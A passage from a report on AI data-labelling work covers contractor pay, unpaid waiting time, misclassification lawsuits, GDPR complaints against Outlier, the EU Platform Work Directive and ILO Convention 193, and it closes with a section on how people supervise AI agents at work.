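| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Various |
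| Consultants | $95 | Mercor |
| Generalists with a good degree | $50–$60 | Mercor |

Surge AI's rate for a management consultant is three to five times Mercor's, though Surge may be seeking more senior people. The *AI Training Rate Card*, a more systematic comparison by the job board AITraining.jobs, shows that the median rate for US residents in law, medicine and finance is $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In a typical field, the best-paying platform offers a little over four times as much as the worst. These comparisons still group very different jobs together, since "medicine" can mean a surgeon writing a rubric or a nurse checking a transcript.

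Across all fields and countries, the median advertised rate in December 2026 was $50 an hour, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms (AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). That is far above the $2 to $6 an hour typical of Mechanical Turk, but the $50 is an advertised rate, while the Mechanical Turk estimates included unpaid time.

### What people actually earn

Mercor reports an average contracted rate of $90 an hour, while EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives $110 for October 2026. A few high earners can raise such an average well above what most contractors earn. For example, if 90 contractors earn $50 an hour and ten earn $450, the average is $90.

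An hourly rate also doesn't show how many hours people get. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day, twice the figure in an earlier Bloomberg report that Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* cites. About 30,000 people work on the platform each week, so this averages at least $133 a day each. If Mercor pays out that much seven days a week, the average contractor gets about $930 a week, equivalent to a little over ten hours' work at $90 an hour.

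This estimate is rough because the contractor count and the payout come from different months, and both come from Mercor. But it fits the company's advertisement for generalists, which asks for 10 to 20 hours a week, and it shows that a good hourly rate may not replace a salary. Some people earn much more than average, including a playwright who told Dzieza of earning $10,000 a month.

Pay can differ enormously between contractors. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who did data work on top of a medical job and earned as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week. The other contractor had years of experience and was still searching several platforms for projects. Developers probably have to pay radiologists so much because radiologists already have well-paid work, so the highest rates tend to go to people who need the money least.

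Unpaid time also reduces the effective hourly rate, as it did for microtasks. Outlier advertised $50 an hour for R's mathematics work, but half the tasks it assigned were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If the model solved one of R's problems quickly, Outlier judged it too easy and paid nothing. If R spent one hour on a problem that was accepted, one on reviews and one on problems the model solved quickly, R would earn $75 for three hours, half the advertised rate. circe adds that R had done two hours of unpaid onboarding.

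Experience doesn't necessarily bring higher pay. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model, with no extra time. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed at Mercor described something similar. Confidentiality agreements make it harder to move to a better-paying vendor, because workers can describe their past work only in general terms. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that this silence gives the AI developers their "pricing power".

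### Getting the work and losing it

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the people who take these jobs: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra money, and graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. To apply for Mercor's generalist job, a person sends a CV, talks to an AI interviewer for three minutes and takes a short paid test. In the advertisement, Mercor describes the client only as "a leading AI lab" and warns that the project may end early.

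Because an AI interview costs very little, a vendor can interview many more people than it needs. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. Mercor also had contractors run a program called Insightful, which timed their work to the second. Chris, who used to write for reality television, switched it off to read instructions and sometimes kept working unpaid so he would not appear slow.

On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and people dropped whatever they were doing to get some before the tasks ran out. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, waited five weeks for a project that always seemed about to start. When it did start, tasks arrived at seven in the evening, when her child was home.

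People in the industry told Dzieza that these stops and starts come from the way developers build models. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a vendor. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until there is enough data for a batch, and then the job stops while the developer tests whether the data helped. The developer may then want something slightly different that takes longer to produce. The vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or asks people to work faster. The developer may instead want only organic chemists, have enough data, or have found a cheaper vendor.

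This explains the interruptions, but not why contractors should bear their whole cost. A vendor could pay a retainer during a pause and charge the developer for it, though it might lose the contract to a competitor that didn't. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

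Time pressure can also damage the data. A retail expert on one project had to write requests for stock-management dashboards that a model would get wrong. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word the request so that they could not answer it. She then used another chatbot to make it sound human. Mercor forbids this because it sells verified human expertise, but the shorter target made it harder to do the work honestly.

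### xAI and the end of generalist jobs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 generalist annotators in September 2025, circe writes, "in one fell swoop on a Friday night". New Stardom's *Understanding Remote AI and Data Annotation Jobs* describes the cut as part of a restructuring. The company turned to specialist tutors instead, hired for their knowledge of particular fields.

Generalist and specialist jobs overlap more than their titles suggest. Khaleda Khan is one of four journalists interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. She worked on xAI's chatbot, Grok, for six months, after which the company did not renew her contract. She corrected Grok's transcripts of different accents, helped it learn Hindi and Urdu, and traced how it had arrived at false statements about crime and politics. Much of this was close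 to editing, and many of her colleagues were writers.

Other evidence suggests that specialists are taking a growing share of the work. Experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS. But generalist work has not disappeared. In the autumn of 2025, Mercor had about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In early November it ended the project, although Meta still wanted the tags, and invited the workers to join another called Nova. The new project turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour, a pay cut of 24 per cent.

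### Training a replacement

Several of these people had already lost work to AI. Chris's television show cut him, and he later learned that it had used ChatGPT to draft new episodes. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, lost 85 per cent of her work within a year, which she blames on image generators. The only job advertisements that matched her skills came from companies that wanted to train AI, and she told Dzieza that she "swallowed my hatred and signed up". An Emmy-winning documentary-maker wrote to Mimi: "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave."

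Others are less bitter. A worker quoted in Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (2026) jokes with friends about training AI to take their job. R enjoyed finding problems the model couldn't solve. One Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never make as much money again.

The four journalists in the Reuters Institute article disagree about what their AI work contributes to. Darius Osborne labels AI-generated videos for Meta, which he says uses none of his journalism skills, and the work has convinced him that AI is still a long way from replacing reporters. While working at xAI, Khan wondered whether she was helping to build her replacement, and she was surprised by how soon she was competing with AI as a freelancer. Bisma Farooq, who did piecework in India for the vendor Invisible Technologies, stopped because she felt it was dulling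 her creativity. Khan and Osborne earned more from AI work than from journalism, while Farooq and the fourth journalist, Bettina Blass, usually earned less.

These interviews cannot show how most contractors feel, or that anyone lost their job because of their own data work. Chris lost his before he joined Mercor. A screenwriter who refuses the work probably doesn't change what the model learns, because others will accept it. Taking the money can therefore be a sensible choice, even for someone who wishes nobody would do the work.

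A worker with a master's degree in linguistics spent a year writing three or four rubrics a week for a project that paid for questions the model got wrong. In late 2025 he struggled to complete even one, because the model could find the right paper on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he chose. Everyone else had the same difficulty, and the project soon ended. He had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza. The model may have improved for reasons unrelated to these rubrics, but because the project paid for questions it got wrong, any improvement would reduce what he could produce.

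### How close rubric writers come to coaching

Rubric writers do more than choose between two answers. They set standards by deciding and writing down what an answer must contain and how much each part matters, though they work within the client's brief and another worker reviews what they write. When they write a rubric for a stumper, they also explain in the criteria what the model got wrong. R's corrections were even more specific, because they identified the exact line where the reasoning failed.

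Few of these professionals can follow one system over time. Developers test the effect of a batch of work after the contractors have finished it, and vendors don't usually tell contractors whose model they are working on. The linguist could see that the models had improved but couldn't tell whether his rubrics were the reason. R saw the model use each correction immediately, but only on that problem. None of these contractors had authority to stop or redirect a model, and R couldn't appeal when Outlier closed his account without giving details.

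Blass's job was closer to coaching. She spent a year and a half with tisix.io, a small German company building a tool that turns press releases and police notices into news articles. She knew the company and the product, and wrote the rules the tool followed, such as putting the most important facts first. Over that period she could have seen whether a rule worked and changed it, although the company presumably made the final decisions about the product. This arrangement was much easier for a small company with one tool than it would be for a vendor with thousands of contractors. The job paid less than her journalism, so a role that resembles coaching doesn't necessarily pay well.

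Large developers could give contractors some of the same knowledge without revealing much about their models. circe proposes that developers tell contractors which abilities their data helped improve, and that vendors issue skill certificates that other platforms would accept. Google DeepMind has already credited data and evaluation experts by name in its report on the model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

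## Insecure contracts, worker monitoring and the law, 2025–2026

Mercor and Outlier hire people as independent contractors, so they can stop a project or close an account without owing severance pay. Hiring these workers as employees would not necessarily improve their conditions. About four in five respondents to a 2025 survey of American data workers were employees, and many of them also had low pay, unpaid hours and no health insurance.

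### A survey of 160 data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports the results of a survey by TechEquity, a campaign group, and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), the branch of the Communications Workers of America that organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them, usually for about an hour. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. The questionnaire, titled *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, was open to adults in the United States who had worked with data for AI systems in the previous six months. Content moderators could also take part.

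Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median time with the current employer was one year. Pay depended on the type of contract:

| Contract | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Contractors appear to earn about as much as full-time employees, but the figure for contractors comes from only 21 people. American contractors pay the employer's share of social security tax as well as their own.

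Overall, the medians were $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity convert this to $22,620 a year by assuming 52 paid weeks, which is optimistic for people whose work is irregular.

Most respondents (85 per cent) had to stay available when there were no tasks. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours earns $435 a week, or $11.76 an hour if they also spend eight unpaid hours waiting. More than half of respondents got no pay for qualification tests, and 56 per cent of contractors got none for training.

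Vendors can also leave part or all of a task unpaid. A Telus worker described being allowed five minutes to check each YouTube video, though some were hours long. A worker who takes ten minutes is paid for five, which cuts the effective rate from $14 an hour to $7. A former Outlier worker had two hours to get a model to misbehave and earned nothing if they failed.

These limits can also affect the data. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's model, instead of researching it themselves.

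Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months for unspecified breaches of the "community guidelines" and got only what looked like template replies from support. A manager the worker happened to know eventually reversed the suspension. Only 14 per cent of respondents said their employer had made completely clear how to remain in good standing.

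Employers provided health insurance to 23 per cent of respondents, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The median of 29 paid hours is just below the 30 at which large American employers generally have to offer health insurance. The survey doesn't show whether vendors limit hours to avoid this requirement.

Some respondents had been promoted, but most said there was no clear way to advance. One worker with a PhD, recruited for expertise in biology, ended up doing the same tasks as people without a higher degree. Another said that promised raises were often followed by layoffs. Many still wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved, because they could work from home and choose their hours. A third of respondents had a disability, and some interviewees said they or their colleagues could not do an ordinary office job.

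### How far to trust a union's sample

People who follow a union or a workers' group online are more likely than others to have a grievance. The questionnaire also listed helping organisations "build worker power" among its aims, which may have put off people content with their jobs. AWU already organised Google's raters, so the sample probably contains too many of them.

The results therefore can't show what share of American data workers have been suspended. Even with a random sample of 160 people, the estimate would range from about 24 to 38 per cent. The report also presents some figures carelessly. It gives the proportion of contractors as both 19 and 23 per cent, and says that 87 per cent of respondents "regularly" get tasks they aren't trained for. That figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". About 46 per cent said it happened several times a week or more.

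The survey is much better evidence that unpaid waiting and unexplained suspensions occur at several vendors. Workers at different companies describe both, and older research on Mechanical Turk also found them.

In Oxford Economics' survey for Scale AI, 94 per cent of respondents had other work, studies or caring duties. In the union's survey, 45 per cent had no other job. The two figures are compatible, since a parent with no other job belongs in both groups. Data work looks like a supplement in Scale AI's survey and a livelihood in the union's, but neither shows how many people could manage without the money. Vendors' payroll records would be a better source on hours and earnings than either survey, because they cover everyone the vendors pay.

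Mercor replied that some people had expected something like a full-time job, but that doesn't settle whether its contractors should legally count as employees.

### The tests for misclassification

Misclassification matters because American contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or insurance against injury at work. A worker whose contract calls them self-employed can still be an employee under federal wage law. The test is "economic reality", meaning whether the person depends on the company for work or is really running a business. Courts consider factors such as how much the company controls the work, whether the worker can make a profit or loss through their own decisions, and how permanent the relationship is.

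California has a stricter rule, known as the ABC test. It treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves all three of these points:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control in doing the work.
- **B.** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C.** The worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

On the first point, a vendor can argue that raters choose their hours, refuse tasks and work for competitors, while workers can point to timers, monitoring software and suspensions. The second is harder for the vendor, because a company that sells training data has trouble arguing that making it is outside its usual business. It may, however, present itself as a marketplace that only introduces workers to clients. The third could be difficult to establish even for highly paid experts, since a surgeon with an independent practice, for example,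 is in business to perform surgery rather than to write rubrics.

Scale AI faced two wage lawsuits in San Francisco within a month. Steve McKinney sued in December 2024 and Amber Rogowicz in January 2025, both alleging that the company had misclassified and underpaid its workers. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI's compliance with federal wage law but dropped the investigation in May 2025, according to TechCrunch. The same month, a proposed class action in California accused Surge AI of misclassifying people who worked through its DataAnnotation platform. Contractors have brought similar claims against Mercor.

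These are allegations. Cases like them often end in a settlement or private arbitration, which can get workers some money without deciding whether they were employees. A court ruling can have much larger consequences. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

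### Dismissals at GlobalLogic and a strike at Covalen

In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in WIRED that more than 200 people rating Google's AI products through GlobalLogic had lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts. Some were "super raters" with advanced degrees. Raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned more than those doing the same work through its subcontractors. Raters had been campaigning for equal pay, paid leave and more secure jobs. Two of them filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, saying they had been dismissed unfairly. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and responsible for working conditions.

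The cuts came during the campaign, which makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. Google may have needed less rating, and automation could also have contributed, since one rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some tasks involved rating an AI's attempts at rating. GlobalLogic's records could help separate these explanations. If retaliation was the cause, organisers should have lost their jobs more often than colleagues with similar duties and performance. If Google needed less of one kind of work, the cuts should have fallen on the people who did it, whether or not they supported the union.

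Workers at Covalen, a Dublin outsourcing company, went on strike over redundancies in January 2026. They moderated content and did AI work for Meta. As employees in Ireland, they had some protections that American contractors lack. An Irish employer planning collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives for at least 30 days, which gave Covalen's workers time to contest the terms on which they left. But the law guarantees redundancy pay only to people with two years' service, so a worker with the one-year median tenure in the American survey would not qualify. It also doesn't require employers to negotiate with a union, or clients such as Meta to keep buying the work.

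### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Three other organisations helped, including DiPLab, a research group in Paris. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. Like other platforms' totals, this probably includes many inactive accounts.

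The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, and that Outlier records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Some of the trackers allegedly belonged to other companies. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, describes pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, which are small pieces of code that send those companies data about what someone does on a website, usually to target or measure advertising.

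Workers also had to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, and sometimes repeat the check without being told why. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) adds that Outlier allegedly failed to answer requests for personal data.

noyb brought the complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Three of its rules matter most here. A company needs a legal basis for collecting personal data and must not collect more than its purpose requires. It needs an additional justification, such as explicit consent, to identify someone from biometric data such as the shape of a face. When people ask for a copy of their data, it normally has one month to respond.

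Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of early November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, which weakens Scale AI's defence, because a worker who can't earn anything without accepting the trackers has little freedom to refuse. Scale AI could rely on a different legal basis for some of the monitoring, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but it would then have to show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate.

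Scale AI does have a problem with fraud. People can sell or share accounts, and they can paste in a chatbot's answers. Researchers have used keystroke records to help detect such pasting on Mechanical Turk. A face check at registration and a record of pasted text might be justified. It is much harder to see how a TikTok pixel would help detect fraud, or why the company would need to replay every session in full.

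Rijo asks whether regulators will fine a company with no EU base. They can, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. Because Scale AI has no main office there, it can't have a single national regulator handle the complaints, which may explain why noyb filed in four countries. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though collecting it from a company with few European assets could be difficult. An order to change how Outlier works might matter more than a fine to the people using it.

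### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under its best-known rule, if the facts indicate that a platform controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This is similar to California's approach, but the details depend on how each country defines employment. A French and an Austrian rater doing the same Outlier tasks could therefore be classified differently.

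Most of the directive's rules on automated management also cover people who are genuinely self-employed, so workers don't have to prove they are employees to be protected by them. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and assess them. A person must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and workers can ask for a human review of important decisions. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*).

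These rules would have helped the Outlier worker who was suspended for three months. They would have required a person to make the decision and give reasons for it, and they would have let the worker challenge it without knowing a friendly manager. They would not have guaranteed the worker any tasks afterwards.

Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before making major changes to their automated systems, and give workers a private way to contact each other. This private channel may be especially useful to raters, who work from home and rarely meet. Platforms must declare work in the country where the person does it, even if they are based elsewhere, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

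Most EU governments missed the deadline to implement the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia as having the required laws on 1 December. Haász, citing the news site EUobserver, adds Lithuania, for a total of four out of 27. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warned some governments planned to weaken existing labour laws in the process.

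The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. Of the four countries where noyb filed complaints, only Italy had done so. But the GDPR is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so noyb could use it without waiting for national parliaments. It can also apply to some of the same practices. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

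The European Commission can take governments to court if they miss the deadline for writing a directive into national law. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay with a directive protecting whistleblowers. Such fines go to the EU budget rather than to the people left unprotected by the delay.

### The first global treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions set the ILO's standards, adopted Convention 193, a treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty covers online work, including data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

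Under the convention, everyone who works through a platform should have the right to join a union and bargain collectively, and should be protected from discrimination, forced labour and unsafe conditions. Workers can also ask for a written explanation and a review involving a human when an automated decision withholds their pay or closes their account. A guaranteed minimum wage applies only to employees, though governments have to consider whether one should apply to everyone else. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, a preliminary legal analysis, describes this as adapting protections to a worker's status without excluding the self-employed, but on pay, a rater who earns $3 an hour as a contractor may be little better off than if they were excluded.

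The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* may not cover some vendors, because it defines a digital labour platform as one that organises or facilitates paid work "using automated decision-making systems". Outlier should easily meet this definition. A labelling office where supervisors hand out the work might not, even if its employees do the same tasks for the same developer. Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* points out that the obligations extend to intermediaries that make platform work available, so a platform couldn't escape them simply by adding a staffing firm.

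The convention binds only countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it, and SOMO found that 20 of the 30 vendors it identified have their headquarters there. Britain abstained. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, who was living in Brighton and preparing to start a PhD in literature when he found Outlier through an online advertisement. The EU directive doesn't cover him because Britain has left the EU, and the convention won't help him unless Britain ratifies it.

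Delegates also ran out of time to finish a recommendation explaining how to apply the convention, so governments that ratify it will have to work out many of the details themselves.

### Which remedy fits which problem

How much a higher minimum wage helps depends on which hours it covers. The employee in the earlier example has 29 paid hours at $15 and eight hours of unpaid waiting. Under US federal law, an employer can usually meet the minimum by averaging a week's pay over all the hours worked. This worker's average is $11.76, well above the federal minimum of $7.25, so counting the waiting time would not raise their pay. A $15 minimum for all 37 hours would raise it from $435 to $555 a week.

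The employer could respond to a higher minimum wage by hiring elsewhere. Kirn Gill, the Telus rater, earned $14 an hour in Missouri when the state minimum was $13.75, and he expected to lose his job when the minimum rose to $15. A remote vendor can replace a worker in Missouri with someone in a lower-wage state or country much more easily than a restaurant can. A national minimum would prevent vendors from replacing workers with people in lower-wage states, but not with people in other countries.

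Employee status would give people who are now contractors a minimum wage, overtime and, in the United States, the legal right to form a union. But part-time employees had the lowest hourly pay in the union's survey, and GlobalLogic's direct employees could lose their jobs too. Some reclassified workers could also lose the freedom to choose their hours. The law doesn't require employers to set fixed hours, but a vendor that has to pay for waiting time has a reason to do so.

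Legal duties on developers would deal better with sudden cancellations, since developers decide when the work stops. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want developers to share legal responsibility with their vendors as joint employers and take part in union negotiations. The law could also require developers to provide notice and severance payments, which could have softened the loss of Sama's Meta contract. Such a rule would cover many workplaces at once, because Google and Microsoft each use about 15 vendors, though developers might respond by using fewer, larger ones.

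Voluntary standards for buyers exist, including TechEquity's contracting standard and the sourcing guidelines from the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that no major technology company has put them into practice.

Disclosure is cheaper and suits problems caused by secrecy, such as unexplained suspensions. Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project, publishes platform scores, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Scale AI's Remotasks got one point out of ten in one of its ratings. Like Turkopticon's reviews of requesters, the scores can warn workers and embarrass companies, but workers with no better offer may take the job anyway. Publishing what the client pays for each hour of work could have more effect, because it would give workers something to bargain with.

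Collective bargaining can cover pay, notice and monitoring in one agreement. In 2024, contractors who worked on Google Help for Accenture won a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. The ban covers much the same kind of recording that noyb is asking four regulators to examine at Outlier. Accenture's workers could form a recognised union because they were employees. Independent contractors in the United States have no such right under federal labour law, and may be accused of price-fixing if they agree on a rate together. Bargaining with a vendor also doesn't stop the client from taking its work elsewhere, as Appen's raters discovered after winning their raise.

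## Supervising AI agents at work, 2025–2026

Most people who supervise AI agents are programmers, researchers and office staff who hand part of their own work to an agent and remain responsible for the result. They do not work for data vendors. An agent may work for an hour before it produces anything to judge, so its supervisor has to decide when to check on it as well as whether its work is good.

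### Four ways to supervise an agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to go through 200 unpaid invoices and write to the customers. An employee could supervise it in four ways:

1. Approve each action. The agent drafts an email and waits for permission to send it, 200 times. At 30 seconds an email, this takes an hour and 40 minutes.
2. Approve the plan. The agent proposes a reminder for everyone whose payment is more than 30 days late. The employee tells it to leave out customers who have disputed a bill, then lets it run.
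3. Watch and interrupt. The agent sends the emails without asking. The employee follows its progress and stops it on noticing a letter to a customer who has already paid.
4. Check the result. When the agent has finished, the employee reads its summary and perhaps a sample of the emails.

Approving each action is the only method that gives the employee a chance to stop every mistake, but it removes much of the reason for having an agent. Checking the result takes the least time and suits work that is easy to undo, such as changing a price on a web page, but not work that can't be undone, such as sending 200 emails.

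Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that even when people supervise fewer steps, someone still has to limit what the agent may do, record what it did, test the outcome and repair any damage. They recommend concentrating human attention just before actions that are hard to reverse, that affect other people or about which the agent is very uncertain. The invoice agent, for example, could read the accounts freely but wait for approval before sending its first batch.

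They also looked for these arrangements in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 documents, but only six made clear when someone could stop the agent, and only two how to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo chose technically detailed documents, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so the count doesn't show that agents lack them. It does suggest that a company choosing an agent will find it easier to learn what the agent can do than how to stop it.

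### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Some of the most detailed records of people supervising agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files, runs commands and tests its own work. When Anthropic conducted its first large study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

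Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without their approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

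Both figures can rise because interrupting an agent partly replaces approving its commands in advance. New users can refuse a command before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users who have turned off approval requests have to step in while the agent is working, so their higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that they find more mistakes.

Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but they may also give it harder tasks, which would need more correction. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Even they left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and the records don't show whether they were watching during those turns.

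The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the very longest turns changed much, with the longest one in a thousand growing from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it technical information it lacked, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in roughly 3 per cent of turns. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it, so much of the supervision consisted of answering questions.

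Programmers are an unusual group to generalise from because they can run code and see whether it works before anyone depends on it. Checking a legal opinion, by contrast, may take as much expertise as writing one. Anthropic's data also covered only its own customers, and the company used its Claude models to classify what those customers were doing.

Its data on agents built by other companies is broader, although nearly half of those agents' actions were also in software. People appeared to have some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People may be supervising the hardest tasks least closely, because long tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one.

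### Research agents at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The models improved during this time, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated and may have got better at choosing suitable ones.

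Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Across all kinds of work, 54 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 65 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour ones either failed or needed a person's help. An earlier company report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that in the six months before September, people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without the interventions. People still set the research priorities, decided which results to pursue and chose whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

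The number of agents limits how closely anyone can watch them. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days. A researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Nobody could approve all this work step by step, though some of it needs no attention until it is finished.

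Anthropic reported a similar change in its own research, estimating that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means the model did most of a task from a broad request, with a person supervising. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate.

When agents do this much, checking their results becomes a large job. On 6 October, OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", which someone has to read before discarding it.

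### Employees who manage agents outside software

Evidence from other occupations is much thinner. CNA's *More Singapore workers managing bots as firms ramp up AI use* (2026) reports that workers in Singapore are increasingly managing agents, and Wong (2026) introduces viewers to the term "AI agent manager" in *Agentic AI*.

Most companies have not gone far with this change. According to Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, 28.5 per cent of firms have adopted AI and only 3.8 per cent have fully integrated it into their main business processes. These figures cover every kind of AI, including simple chatbots, so the share of firms with staff who supervise agents must be lower than 28.5 per cent.

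The job descriptions of employees who supervise agents may not mention this work. In a survey by NTUC LearningHub, a training provider linked to Singapore's trade unions, about 27 per cent of business leaders said job scopes accurately reflected how agents were involved in daily work (Chok, 2026, *27% of businesses say roles accurately reflect AI involvement*). Most of the leaders were confident about supervising agents, but this is weak evidence that they would notice a mistake.

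Microsoft's 2026 survey of working life found that the most advanced AI users in Singapore, whom it calls "Frontier Professionals", spend less effort doing tasks and more setting direction and judging quality, TechNode Global reports. Setting direction and judging quality are also part of a coach's job. But Microsoft sells AI tools, and people who already had senior jobs may have been more likely to become advanced users.

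*Fixing the 'bottom rung'* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore's employers used to hire junior programmers to write routine code and now expect them to check AI-written drafts for security, logic and suitability for the business. Checking code for security flaws is hard for someone who has written little code. If AI agents do the routine work, employers will have to find another way for beginners to learn enough to supervise them.

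### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

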